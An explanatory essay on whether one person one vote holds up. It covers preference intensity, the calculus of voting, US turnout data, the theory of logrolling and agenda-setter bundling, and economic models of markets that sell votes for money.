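# Vote trading, money and vote markets: does one person one vote hold up, and what would happen if votes could be sold?

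## One person one vote, strength of preference and the value of a single vote

One person one vote is the principle that every voter casts the same number of ballots and every ballot counts equally. Majority rule is the usual way to decide between two options, and the option with more than half of the votes wins. Most democracies claim to follow one person one vote, but few apply it everywhere. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court required states to draw legislative districts of roughly equal population, but Wyoming and California still elect two senators each despite their very different populations.

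People also exchange votes, or propose to. In logrolling, voters (usually legislators) trade votes, with one supporting another's bill in return for support on their own. Vote buying means giving a voter money or goods in return for a vote, a promise to vote a certain way, or abstention. A vote market would let people openly buy and sell the right to cast a vote for money. Quadratic voting charges the square of the number of votes cast on an issue, in money or credits, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Casella and Macé (2020) argue in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* that such exchanges are appealing because voters would like more influence on the questions they care most about and would give up influence on others to get it.

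### What a majority vote leaves out

Suppose that 100 people vote on a measure that would leave 51 of them better off by 1 unit each and the other 49 worse off by 10 units each. It passes, 51 to 49. The winners gain 51 units in total and the losers lose 490, so the group ends up 439 units worse off. This can happen without cheating or mistaken votes because a ballot records which outcome a voter prefers but not preference intensity, meaning how much the voter gains or loses from an outcome.

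The numbers in this example are extreme, but much smaller differences can cause the same problem. A majority decision lowers the total whenever the losers' average loss, divided by the winners' average gain, exceeds the ratio of winners to losers. At 51 to 49 that ratio is 1.04, so the total falls if the losers care over about 4% more than the winners. At 60 to 40 they have to care more than one and a half times as much, and at 90 to 10 more than nine times. If both sides care equally on average, the majority's choice also gives the larger total. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in a draft of *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, explain that majority rule follows the median voter, while a planner who wanted the largest total would follow the mean. In the example the median voter gains 1, but the average across all voters is a loss of 4.39.

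Whether that is a fault in the rule depends on the standard used to judge it. It is not a fault by the standard of equal say, under which a voting rule should give each person the same power over the result. Majority rule does this about as well as any rule could when there are two options. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for two options that always gives an answer, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single change of mind break a tie. The 51 to 49 vote did go wrong by the standard of utilitarian welfare, which is the sum of all voters' gains and losses from a decision. Economists who write about vote trading mostly use this second standard.

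Utilitarian welfare requires comparing one person's loss with another's gain, and economists have argued for most of a century about whether anyone can do that. Lionel Robbins held in 1932 that no observation could settle whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. People's choices show how they rank outcomes, and their choices among gambles can show that a voter minds one outcome twice as much as another. But these choices don't show how one person's scale compares with another's. If we rewrite each opponent's loss as 0.5 instead of 10 and shrink all their other gains and losses in the same proportion, they would still make exactly the same choices, but the total for the measure would change from minus 439 to plus 26.5. Still, people make rough comparisons between one person's loss and another's gain all the time, and few would hesitate to say that losing a house to a new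 road is worse than saving two minutes on the drive to work is good.

Money offers a common scale for strength of preference, though a flawed one. A person who would pay 1,000 dollars to stop a measure may care more than one who would pay 10, or may just be richer. Some things are also hard to price at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) gives the example of two candidates who differ only in how many lives would be lost through their conduct of a war.

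If we asked voters how strongly they feel and added up the answers, they could exaggerate without losing anything. Each of the 51 supporters could report a gain of 1,000, each opponent could reply with a loss of 10,000, and the side that exaggerated most would win. A report of intensity is believable only if the voter has to give something up to make it. This is the basic argument for letting voters give up money or other votes to back up their reports.

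In the same example, the 49 opponents could each put in a little over 2 units and give all 51 supporters 2 units apiece to drop the measure. Everyone would then be better off than if it had passed, which makes the deal a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. But if a tie defeats the measure, the opponents can block it more cheaply by paying a single supporter 2 units to switch. The other 50 supporters then lose the gain they would have had and receive nothing. That loss is an externality, an effect of a trade on people who are not party to it. Here the total still rises by 439, but with other numbers the same kind of trade would lower it. Casella and Macé see no immediate reason to expect such effects to be positive on balance.

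### What a single vote is worth to its holder

A vote is pivotal if it changes the result when cast the other way. In the 51 to 49 vote each supporter is pivotal, given that a tie defeats the measure, and no opponent is, since one more convert would only make it 52 to 48. At 60 to 40 nobody on either side is pivotal. In a national election the chance of being pivotal is tiny, and the economist Anthony Downs, in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), drew the awkward conclusion that for most people the cost of voting seems to exceed anything they could expect to get from it. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook turned the problem into a formula in 1968, the calculus of voting. A person votes if

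pB − C + D > 0

where p is the chance that the vote is pivotal, B the benefit to the voter if the preferred side wins, C the cost of voting in time and trouble, and D the satisfaction of having done one's duty.

If p is one in ten million and B is 10,000 dollars, a large stake in an election, then pB is a tenth of a cent. If the trip to the polling station takes 15 dollars' worth of time, the voter has a net loss of 14.999 dollars before D is added. For pB alone to cover the trip, B would have to be 150 million dollars.

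Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, estimate a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote for American presidential voters in very close states. In safe states such as California, the chance is far smaller. An older method treats each voter as a weighted coin toss and calculates the chance of an exact tie. With 100 million voters, each 51% likely to choose the leading candidate, that chance is a decimal point followed by more than 8,600 zeros. The figure is absurdly small because the method assumes that the 51% is known exactly. Suppose instead that the leader's share is known only to fall between 45% and 55%, with every count in that range equally likely. There are ten million such counts and one is a tie, so the chance is one in ten million. This second method better reflects what people know before an election. It also implies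 that one person one vote gives ballots equal weight but not an equal chance of deciding the result, which depends on where the voter lives and how close the race is.

The same arithmetic makes it reasonable for voters to stay ignorant. Car buyers have good reason to read reviews because they have to drive the car they choose. But a voter who spends ten evenings studying the candidates' tax plans, and goes from guessing to being certain which is better, gains at most the same tenth of a cent. For the same reason, a voter loses almost nothing by holding a flattering but false belief about policy.

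A purely self-interested voter would therefore sell cheaply. Someone already on the way to the polls gives up an expected tenth of a cent by voting the other way, so they would gain by accepting one cent. A voter with ten times as much at stake would want just over a cent. Someone who had planned to stay at home would also want the 15 dollars for the trip. Buyers would learn almost nothing from these sellers' asking prices about how strong their preferences are, and if enough of them sold, each could lose 10,000 dollars' worth of outcome in exchange for a few cents.

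Few people are purely self-interested in this sense, and two things could raise the price a great deal. One is concern for others. As an electorate grows, p falls roughly in proportion, but the number of people affected by the result rises in proportion too, so the expected public benefit of a vote does not shrink to nothing. If a voter believes that the better candidate is worth 100 dollars to each of 340 million Americans, the total benefit is 34 billion dollars. With a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, the vote has an expected public benefit of 3,400 dollars, and even someone who counts a stranger's dollar as ten cents has good reason to make a 15-dollar trip to the polls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the objection that a mistaken vote does just as much expected harm, and most voters know little about policy.

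The other is D, which could reflect a sense of duty. Surveys find that most citizens in democracies believe in a duty to vote, by which they seem to mean turning out and voting in good faith for whomever they like. The expressive theory instead compares voting to cheering for a team, which fans do without thinking that it affects the score. Either motive can explain why people vote when pB is negligible. Critics of Riker and Ordeshook complain that D explains too much, since the formula implies that anyone who votes must have had a large enough D. The term is useful only if someone measures it separately from turnout. For a market in votes, the size of D matters more than that of pB. People who think that selling betrays the duty will refuse a cent and may refuse 100 dollars, while people who feel no duty will accept whatever anyone offers.

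### Who votes

More than 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, 64% of those eligible, according to Good Authority's *2024 brought high voter turnout but a growing racial gap*. Midterm elections, which fill Congress but not the presidency, draw fewer people. In November 2026 turnout was 49% on preliminary figures from the University of Florida Election Lab, as Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026) relays from the *Washington Post*. That was the second-highest midterm rate since 1914, a little behind 2018, and half of the eligible population still did not take part. The University of Florida Election Lab counts as eligible all adult residents except non-citizens and people whom state law bars over a felony conviction, plus eligible voters overseas. (Small shareholders in public companies, who face much the same arithmetic, mostly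 leave their shares unvoted.)

American turnout has recently been high by the country's own standards, but the long-term trend elsewhere is downward. Average global turnout fell from 78% in the 1940s to 76% in the 1980s and 66% in 2011–15, according to *Voter Turnout Trends around the World* (2016), a report by the intergovernmental body International IDEA.

Turnout has been high in some states where a vote was more likely to matter. Maine, Minnesota and Michigan were among the states with the highest turnout in 2026, all above 63%, and each had a competitive Senate race. National Popular Vote's *Voter turnout in the seven closely divided battleground states was 11% higher* (2025) makes the same comparison for the 2024 presidential race. That group campaigns to change how Americans elect presidents, and its own figures suggest another explanation, since the seven states also hosted 246 of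 the 262 campaign events. A rise in p from nearly zero to one in ten million is worth a tenth of a cent to the voter in the example, while a volunteer who offers a lift to the polls reduces C by several dollars. That kind of help seems much more likely than the rise in p to be the cause of the higher turnout.

Turnout differs sharply between groups. In 2024, 74.7% of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans voted in 2024?* (2025), which draws on the Census Bureau's survey. In the 2026 midterms, about 27% of eligible 18-to-29-year-olds voted, according to an early estimate reported in Pym's *8 Takeaways From the 2026 Midterms* (2026). That was high for the age group, whose midterm turnout was around 20% in 2010 and 2014. The likelihood of voting also rose with family income in both the 2020 presidential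 election and the 2022 midterms, according to USAFacts' *Who shows up to the midterms?* (2026). The gap by education is wider still. Nearly five in six people with advanced degrees reported voting in 2024, compared with one in three of those who had not finished high school. The effect of income may differ by race. *Racial/Ethnic and Socioeconomic Status Differences in Voting Behavior* cites work by Laurison and colleagues (2022) in which income predicts voting among white Americans but has weaker effects among Black Americans.

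### Whether turnout already measures intensity

Some economists see low turnout as a point in favour of majority rule. If voting is voluntary and takes time and effort, people with a lot at stake are more likely to vote than people with little at stake, so the count reflects strength of preference. John Ledyard formalised the idea in 1984. In his model, two candidates compete for voters who weigh the effort of voting against the chance of deciding the result. Under certain conditions, both candidates adopt the policy that maximises the sum of voters' utilities. Since the candidates are then identical, nobody has a reason to vote and turnout is zero.

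Krishna and Morgan obtained a similar result for fixed options. They found that majority rule picks the utilitarian choice in large elections where voting is costly and voluntary. Suppose the 51 to 49 example is scaled up to ten million people, with voting costs spread evenly from zero upwards in the same way on both sides. People vote if their cost is below their stake multiplied by p, the chance that their vote decides the result. An opponent's stake is ten times a supporter's, so an opponent is ten times as likely to vote if p is the same for both sides. There are then 490 votes against for every 51 in favour, which matches the ratio of total losses to total gains, and the measure fails.

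p will differ slightly between the two sides, because an extra vote is more likely to be pivotal for the side that is behind. This narrows the margin but cannot reverse it. Suppose the opponents, who have the larger total stake, expected to get no more votes than the supporters. Then each opponent's vote would be at least as likely to be pivotal as each supporter's. Since the opponents also have more at stake in total, they would cast more votes, which contradicts the supposition.

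The result depends on its assumptions about costs. In the published *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, Krishna and Morgan (2015) identify conditions on how values, costs and the size of the electorate vary under which a large election makes the utilitarian choice with probability one, and show that it may not do so otherwise. The obvious problem is unequal costs. In the worked example, each side's votes are proportional to its total stake divided by its typical cost. If voting becomes ten times as costly for the opponents, their 490 votes shrink to 49 and the measure passes again, 51 to 49. If the opponents lose only 2 units each instead of 10, doubling their costs is enough.

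Pew Research Center describes 2024's nonvoters as younger than voters and lower in family income, a long-standing pattern. If the only cost of voting were the pay lost while queuing, the poor should vote more than the rich, because they lose less per hour. They vote less, which suggests that other things matter more, such as whether a job allows time off, how often people move and have to register again, how much they already know, and whether a campaign ever contacts them. According to USAFacts, 19.7% of nonvoters in 2024 said they were not interested and 17.8% said they were too busy. The first group is the one the filter is supposed to remove. The second may include people with a great deal at stake, and turnout data alone do not distinguish the two groups.

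A larger difficulty is that the amounts are so small. With p at one in ten million, a voter with 100,000 dollars at stake has a pB of one cent, and a voter with 1,000 dollars at stake has a pB of a hundredth of a cent. The model filters voters by that difference of less than a cent, but actual costs and feelings of duty differ between people by many dollars, and a rainy day or a cash payment for turning out can shift them by as much. In the model, the share of people who vote also falls towards zero as the electorate grows, whereas half to two thirds of Americans vote, so most of them must vote because of D. Turnout will still carry some information about intensity if people who care more about the result also feel a stronger duty or a stronger wish to express themselves, but that is a psychological claim which the theorem does not establish. The filter also affects only who votes, so a voter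 with 1,000 dollars at stake still has the same single vote as one with 100,000.

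## Theory of trading votes for votes

A legislator who badly wants a bridge and cares little about a farm subsidy can trade votes with a colleague who wants the subsidy, a practice called logrolling. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) gave the classic defence of such deals in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They argue that a man who passionately opposes a measure and another who slightly favours it could both gain if the first offered the second something for his vote.

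In Buchanan and Tullock's account, logrolling changes a result only if the minority feels more strongly than the majority. Their example is a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time, which might narrowly pass in a national referendum with the support of people who hardly care. It would have no chance in Congress, because the threatened members' allies would promise support on other bills in return for votes against it. Buchanan and Tullock expect open trading mostly in bodies like Congress, where a fairly small group votes publicly on one measure after another. In a referendum, the secret ballot stops anyone from checking that a partner kept a promise, and the few votes a person could collect would rarely change the result.

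### Three projects

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each want a different project, and each project would leave each of the other two voters 2 units worse off. If they vote on the projects separately, each one fails two to one. The table shows what Ann, Ben and Cara (in that order) would gain or lose from other outcomes, depending on whether a project is worth 5 or 3 to its backer.

| What passes | Projects worth 5 | Projects worth 3 |
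|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ann's and Ben's | 3, 3, −4 | 1, 1, −4 |
| All three | 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1 |

Passing all three projects makes everyone better off if each is worth 5 to its backer and worse off if each is worth 3. Ann and Ben have a reason to vote for each other's project in both cases, but their deal raises the total for all three voters by 2 in the first case and lowers it by 2 in the second. They consider each other's losses and ignore Cara's. They will therefore trade if a project is worth more than 2 to its backer, although it adds to the total only if it is worth more than 4. If a different pair made the deal each year for three years, every voter would gain from two deals and lose from one, ending up 2 units ahead with projects worth 5 and 2 units behind with projects worth 3.

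Vote trading can pass a measure whose total losses exceed its gains, even under Buchanan and Tullock's condition that the minority must feel more strongly than the majority. A backer who gains 3 feels more strongly than either of two opponents who each lose 2, but the opponents together lose 4.

They themselves saw that vote trading can lead to overspending. They imagine a township of 100 farmers who share the cost of repairing local roads equally, with four or five farmers depending on each road. If each repair is voted on separately, every one fails, because most farmers don't use that road. With logrolling, each farmer strikes bargains with 50 others, and these 51 pay only 51 cents of every dollar they vote to spend. They have reason to keep adding repairs until the last dollar spent brings them just 51 cents' worth of benefit. Because the bargains overlap, every road gets more repairs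 than its users would choose if they counted the full cost. A farmer who refused to bargain would do even worse, paying for other people's roads without ever getting his own repaired.

Voters who meet repeatedly may reach the good outcome more easily. Casella and Macé describe a model by Carrubba and Volden (2000) in which legislators vote on each other's projects in every period. Legislators who are patient enough support projects that leave them worse off today, because anyone who broke the arrangement would lose their own projects later.

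### Cycles and the Condorcet winner

The three projects also create a voting cycle, in which a majority prefers a second outcome to the first, a third to the second, and the first to the third. Ann and Ben prefer passing both of their projects to passing none. Ann and Cara would then rather keep only Ann's, which saves each of them 2 units. But Ben and Cara prefer no projects to Ann's alone. The cycle occurs whether the projects are worth 5 or 3.

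An outcome that beats every other in pairwise majority votes is called a Condorcet winner. The three-project example has none. In an appendix to *The Calculus of Consent*, Tullock argued that logrolling will reach the Condorcet winner if one exists, and will end the cycles if none does.

R. E. Park showed in 1967 that a Condorcet winner can only be the outcome the group would reach without trading, so the first claim gives little reason to trade votes. The proof assumes that what people want on one proposal doesn't depend on what happens to the others. If an outcome goes against the majority on any proposal, a majority would prefer to reverse that one decision and leave the rest alone, so the outcome is not a Condorcet winner. Only the outcome that follows the majority on every proposal can be one, and voting without trades already produces it.

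Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, went further and argued that vote trading and cyclical majorities require exactly the same preferences. With three voters, any two are a majority, so if two gain from a trade, a majority prefers the result to the no-trade outcome, and there is no Condorcet winner. In a larger group, two people can gain from a trade that most of the others dislike, so trading can begin even though a Condorcet winner exists.

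### The paradox of vote trading

*The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) gives the best-known example of how trading votes can do harm. Three voters face six proposals, and the table shows what each voter gains or loses if a proposal passes. A proposal that fails counts as zero.

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
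| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Without trading, all six proposals pass by two votes to one and each voter gains 2 overall. But voter 2 dislikes Y more than they like X, and voter 3 dislikes X more than they like Y. So voter 2 agrees to vote against X if voter 3 votes against Y. Both proposals now fail, and each trader gives up a gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 4. Voters 1 and 2 can then make the same kind of trade on W and Z, and voters 1 and 3 on T and V.

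| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After 2 and 3 trade on X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After 1 and 2 trade on W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| After 1 and 3 trade on T and V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every trade gives each partner 2 more units, but after three trades everyone's total has fallen from 2 to 0. A trade can help both partners only if it changes results, so each must hand over a pivotal vote. When voter 2 gives up their pivotal vote on X, the proposal fails, and voter 1, the other supporter, loses 3. Voter 1 loses another 3 on Y for the same reason. In each trade, the two partners gain 4 units between them and the third voter loses 6. Each voter is a partner in two trades and the outsider in one, for a net change of 2 + 2 − 6 = −2.

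Voter 1 couldn't have avoided this by refusing to trade. Voters 2 and 3 can make their first deal without voter 1's consent. That deal leaves voter 1 at −4, and voter 1 can get back to 0 only by trading too. Riker and Brams still thought that occasional trading was probably good for society, but their example doesn't support this view, since even the first trade lowers the total from 6 to 4.

### Where trading stops

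In 1974 the political scientist John Ferejohn wrote that "we really know very little theoretically about vote trading", and theorists mostly left the subject alone for the next four decades. Casella and Palfrey (2018) returned to it in *Trading Votes for Votes*, which sets out a precise trading procedure. Each vote is like a paper ballot for one proposal, and its holder can permanently give it to someone else. People make a trade if everyone involved would be better off if the vote were held immediately afterwards. The distribution of ballots is stable when no such trade remains.

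If only pairs can trade, and they exchange no more ballots than they need to change the results, trading always stops. To see why, we can score each voter by multiplying the number of ballots they hold on each proposal by their stake in it and adding up the products. In Riker and Brams's example, every trader gives away a ballot worth 2 to them and receives one worth 4, so their score rises by 2, while the outsider's score stays the same. Because the number of ballots is fixed, scores can't rise forever, so trading must stop. It may stop at a bad outcome, though, as it does when all three voters' payoffs have fallen to 0.

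A coalition of all three voters could escape from there by agreeing to hand every ballot back, which would return each of them to 2. But then the pairs could start trading again, and the same trades might repeat forever. Casella and Palfrey proved that there is always some sequence of trades that ends, whatever the number of voters and proposals. If every available trade has some chance of happening, the group will eventually reach such an end. If the whole group is free to make a deal together, the end point is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. This is because if everyone could still gain, they would all agree to another trade.

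That is a weak guarantee. If voters 2 and 3, having traded on X and Y, also trade on W and V, only Z and T pass. Voters 2 and 3 then get 5 each and voter 1 gets −8. No pair of voters can improve on this outcome, and neither can all three together, so it is stable and Pareto optimal. But the total has fallen from 6 to 2.

Trading also doesn't always reach the Condorcet winner when there is one. It does if there are only three voters or only two proposals. But Casella and Palfrey give an example with five voters and three proposals in which passing all three is the Condorcet winner, and three trades leave only one proposal passing. Three of the five voters prefer the original outcome but can't restore it, because an opponent of one of the defeated proposals now holds three of the five ballots on that proposal. The trades reduce the sum of gains and losses from 5 to 1.

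Tullock's second claim has a little more support, since the theorem shows that trading can always come to an end. But a majority may still prefer another outcome to the one where trading stops, so the cycles among outcomes remain.

Voters in this procedure are short-sighted, and one might expect foresight to help. Casella and Macé describe an extension in which people judge a trade by where the whole chain of trades will end. It turns out to make matters worse. Sometimes no stable end point is within reach. If a Condorcet winner exists, trading can't end there at all, because people who foresaw a return to the no-trade outcome would have no reason to begin. (In a later laboratory experiment by Casella and Palfrey, participants did not show this kind of foresight.)

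### When voters do not know each other's preferences

Most of this theory assumes that voters know how much everyone else has at stake. In *Equilibria and group welfare in vote trading systems*, Jones (2025) instead assumes that they know how opinions and stakes are spread across the population, but not what their trading partner wants. A trade may then change nothing, because the partner was already on the same side or because the vote isn't close. When support and opposition mirror each other, a voter's best strategy is to give up a vote on the issue that matters less to them for a vote on the one that matters more. Jones finds that such trades usually lower the group's total welfare.

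A simple count helps explain both the rule and the exceptions. Suppose two members of an 11-person committee trade votes and overturn two majorities of six to five. On each issue, one trader was in the majority and the other in the minority, so five of the other nine members lose and four gain. If stakes are similar on both sides, those nine members' net loss on each issue is about one person's average stake. The committee's total welfare therefore rises only if the two traders together gain more than about two average stakes, which is hard if most people care a lot and much easier if most are nearly indifferent.

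A 2024 draft of Jones's paper gives figures for several such committees. About 24.5% of trades help the group when most voters have little at stake, but none do when most have a lot at stake. The share rises to around 95% in a case built to favour trading, where half the voters strongly oppose each proposal and the other half barely support it. Even in that case, the gains shrink when everyone can trade, because each trade is then less likely to decide the result.

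Jones also built a committee from real opinions in the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. Respondents had rated how strongly they supported or opposed government action on inequality and more government regulation. About 38.5% of trades between these two issues would help the group, so a typical trade would probably do harm. But a seven-point survey scale only roughly measures what people stand to gain or lose. The two issues are also closely related, unlike the bridge and the farm subsidy, so the result could be different for two unrelated bills.

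### Bundling by an agenda setter

Whoever decides what goes into a bill can arrange an exchange of votes without anyone making a promise. Putting Ann's and Ben's projects into one bill has the same effect as a deal between them. Buchanan and Tullock noticed something similar in elections, which they called implicit logrolling. People may vote for a party because of one policy even though they dislike all its others.

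Câmara and Eguia (2017), in *Slicing and Bundling*, study an agenda setter who has no vote but chooses the bills and wants to pass as much of a programme as possible. Their main example has the same numbers as the three projects worth 3 to their backers. All three fail if the group votes on them one at a time. A single bill containing all three fails unanimously, because everyone would lose 1. A bill with Ann's and Ben's projects passes, but Cara's then fails because there is no project left to pair with it.

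The agenda setter can pass everything by cutting each project in half:

- The first bill contains half of Ann's project and half of Ben's. Each of them gains 1.5 from their own half and loses 1 from the other, so both vote for it, while Cara loses 2.
- The second bill contains the rest of Ann's project and half of Cara's. Ann and Cara vote for it.
- The third bill contains the remaining halves of Ben's and Cara's projects, and those two vote for it.

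Everyone gains half a unit from each of two bills and loses 2 units from the other, so they all end up 1 unit worse off, as they would have under the single bill they unanimously rejected.

The same logic holds beyond this example. If a majority would reject the whole programme as a single bill but accept some smaller bill, the agenda setter's best plan never leaves a majority strictly better off, because the agenda setter could otherwise add more unwanted policy to the bills until the gain was gone.

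Câmara and Eguia suggest two defences, a unanimity rule and a limit of one bill. Unanimity works well for the three projects. It would block every mixture of them when they are worth 3 and allow a single bill with all three when they are worth 5, although it would also let any one voter hold out for a better deal. The case for a one-bill limit is narrower because it rests on a theorem that applies if all voters rank the policies in the same order, which Ann, Ben and Cara do not. Under that limit, the agenda setter could combine Ann's and Ben's projects with half of Cara's in the one bill. Ann and Ben would break even and let it pass, and Cara would lose 2.5 instead of 1.

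Other work on bundling suggests that separate bills are better. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) assumes that every issue matters equally to every voter. Separate votes then give the largest possible total welfare. Voting on a random bundle does slightly better on average than a coin toss, but a hostile agenda setter can do much more damage. In one example, seven voters each support four of nine proposals. Seven of the proposals have a majority of four to three, and the other two have no support. Each voter opposes five of the nine, so the bundle fails by seven votes to none.

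Jones and Christakis (2025), in *Why Trump’s ‘One Big Beautiful Bill’ Is Bad for Democracy*, applied the method to American voters' opinions on 11 issues, including immigration, taxes on millionaires and health spending. They checked every way of grouping the issues into bills. In the most extreme case, a committee that agreed on 10 of 11 proposals would reject all 10 once someone had sorted them into three bills. This requires an agenda setter who knows everyone's preferences and faces no amendments. Jones and Christakis recommend a separate bill for each issue. That rule would prevent this kind of manipulation, but it would also make it harder for Ann, Ben and Cara to pass their projects when these are worth 5, because they would have to trust each other through three separate votes.

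## Theory of selling votes for money

To trade votes for votes, a legislator has to find a colleague who cares most about a different bill. Money removes that obstacle, because a seller can spend it on anything. Economists who study vote markets usually assume that votes can be transferred before the poll and that the sale is enforceable. *Democracy Undone. Systematic Minority Advantage in Competitive Vote Markets* (Casella and Turban, 2014), for instance, treats a sold vote as the buyer's property. In a real election, the secret ballot makes a sale hard to enforce because the buyer can't check how the seller voted.

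Models of trade among voters often let everyone borrow freely, so a rich voter can't outbid a poor one who cares more. This assumption leaves out one of the main moral objections to selling votes, that it would favour the rich, and makes the market look better than it would be in practice.

### Why no price clears the market

*Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) gives an example with three voters, whom Casella and Macé call Ann, Alex and Bob. Ann would gain 12 from a proposal, Alex would gain 10 and Bob would lose 30. Ann and Alex outvote Bob, and the group ends up 8 worse off. If Bob paid each of them 13 to let the proposal fail, Ann would be 1 better off than if it had passed, and Alex would be 3 better off. Bob would lose 26 instead of 30.

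In a competitive market, buyers and sellers take the price as given, and the price settles where the number of items for sale equals the number people want to buy. No price makes these numbers equal for the three votes. Bob already has one vote and needs only one more for a majority, so he won't pay anything for a second additional vote. The deal at 13 each would require him to buy two.

| Price of a vote | Votes Bob wants | Votes for sale |
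|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | None | Ann's and Alex's |
| Between 12 and 30 | One | Ann's and Alex's |
| Between 10 and 12 | One | Alex's, and then Ann's too |
| Below 10 | One | None |

The third row looks the most promising. At a price of 11, Alex prefers the money to the proposal, and Ann prefers the proposal. But once Alex has sold, Bob has two of the three votes, and Ann's vote can no longer change the outcome. She would then sell it for any positive price, so there are two votes for sale and only one buyer.

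A vote is useful only for the influence it gives, which depends on who holds all the other votes. This makes it different from a good like bread, which feeds its owner no matter how much bread other people have.

The market can fail even when nobody knows which side will lose. Suppose the three voters know their own views but think each of the others is equally likely to be on either side. If they all keep their votes, each gets the outcome they want three quarters of the time, since they lose only when both others disagree with them. Buying a second vote raises this to certainty, and selling lowers it to one half. A vote is therefore worth a quarter of its holder's stake, which is 7.5 to Bob and 2.5 to Alex. Bob wants to buy at any price below 7.5 and Alex wants to sell at any price above 2.5, so at every price at least one of them wants to trade. But once somebody holds two votes, the third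 is worthless and its owner puts it up for sale.

### A market that clears on average

Casella and colleagues get around the problem by requiring the supply of votes to match demand only on average. In their ex ante equilibrium, traders can randomise between buying and selling, and nobody can do better by changing strategy. When the actual numbers of votes offered and wanted differ, a lottery decides who gets to trade, and each buyer receives either the whole order or nothing.

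If everyone knows that Ann and Alex are for the proposal and Bob is against it, the equilibrium price is 6. Alex offers to sell his vote, Bob tries to buy one, and Ann tosses a coin to decide whether to sell or buy. On average, supply and demand are both 1.5 votes.

Ann is willing to toss a coin because both choices are worth 3 to her:

- If she offers to sell, Bob has two sellers to choose from. She has an even chance of receiving 6, and the proposal fails either way.
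- If she tries to buy, she and Bob compete for Alex's vote. She has an even chance of getting it, in which case she pays 6 for an outcome worth 12 to her. Otherwise Bob gets it and she ends up with nothing.

Bob wins control three quarters of the time, and the average total improves from minus 8 to minus 2. But if he would lose only 15 from the proposal, passing it would be worth 7 to the group, yet all three traders would behave just as before. Bob would still block it three quarters of the time, and the average total would fall from 7 to 1.75.

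Casella and colleagues extend this to any odd number of voters, each equally likely to favour either side. All but the two voters with the highest stakes offer to sell. The voter with the highest stake tries to buy a majority, and the voter with the second-highest randomises between doing the same and selling. Nobody tries to buy just a few votes, because they would be useless against someone with a majority. If any trade happens, one voter decides the outcome alone.

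Provided that the highest stake is at least about 3% above the second-highest, the price of a vote is

p = s / (n + 1)

where n is the number of voters and s is the second-highest stake. It has to leave the voter with that stake indifferent between buying a majority and selling. Buying takes (n − 1)/2 votes on top of the voter's own, and selling would have brought in the price of one vote, so the difference between the two is (n + 1)/2 times the price. For that money the voter gets their way every time instead of half the time, which is worth s/2.

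If there are 501 voters and the second-highest stake is 1,000 dollars, a vote costs about 2 dollars and a majority costs 498 dollars. The buyer gets control of the decision for less than half the second-highest stake.

### Why a count beats one strong preference

The market moves votes towards people who care more, but only one of them ends up controlling the result. With 501 voters, majority rule gives each voter the outcome they want about 51.8% of the time, which is above 50% because their own ballot sometimes decides the result. In the market, the winning buyer always gets the outcome they want, and everyone else gets theirs only when the buyer agrees with them, which is half the time.

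Majority rule's extra 1.8 percentage points for each of 501 voters are worth about nine average stakes in total, while the buyer's extra 50 points in a market are worth half the buyer's stake. The market does better only if the buyer cares about 18 times as much as the average voter. Casella and colleagues put the figure at about 20 times the average of everyone below the top two. The multiple grows with the square root of the electorate, so with a million voters it is about 800. If stakes are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the highest is only about twice the average, and the market does worse than majority rule in a group of any size.

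How strongly the buyer feels is a poor guide to which side has more at stake, because it is almost no evidence about the other 500 people. The buyer may care a great deal and still be on the smaller side. Counting votes uses information from everybody, and in a large group the majority is usually the side with more at stake, provided that both sides care equally on average.

Casella and colleagues assume they do. They also assume the two sides are about equal in size, which leaves out the case that usually motivates vote markets, where an intense minority faces a larger, less interested majority.

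### When everyone knows which side is larger

Casella and Turban study a market in which voters know whether they belong to the majority or the minority. Stakes on both sides come from the same distribution. On each side, only the voter with the highest stake ever tries to buy votes, and everyone else offers to sell.

These two buyers need enough votes to control the decision alone, since they can't rely on their own side. In the example, Ann and Alex both want the proposal to pass, but Alex will sell to Bob unless Ann buys first. An intense voter therefore has to buy from lukewarm allies, so the winning side often ends up with far more than a bare majority, even though each vote costs money.

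As the electorate grows, the minority's chance of winning tends to one half, whatever its size. If 100 voters are on one side and 901 on the other, with stakes spread evenly between 0 and 100, the highest stake will be about 99 among the 100 and about 99.9 among the 901. These two voters, the buyers, are almost evenly matched, although the larger side has about 45,000 units at stake in total and the smaller side about 5,000. If each side wins half the time, the average gain to the winners is about 25,000 units, compared with 45,000 under majority rule.

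The market does less harm when the sides are closer in size. With 400 voters against 601, it lowers the average gain from about 30,000 to 25,000.

Small groups have the same bias to a lesser degree. Casella and Turban find that in groups of any size, the minority wins more often than it would if the side with the larger total value always won. One reason is that the minority's buyer can be more aggressive. The majority wins if nobody buys, so its strongest supporter can sometimes risk selling.

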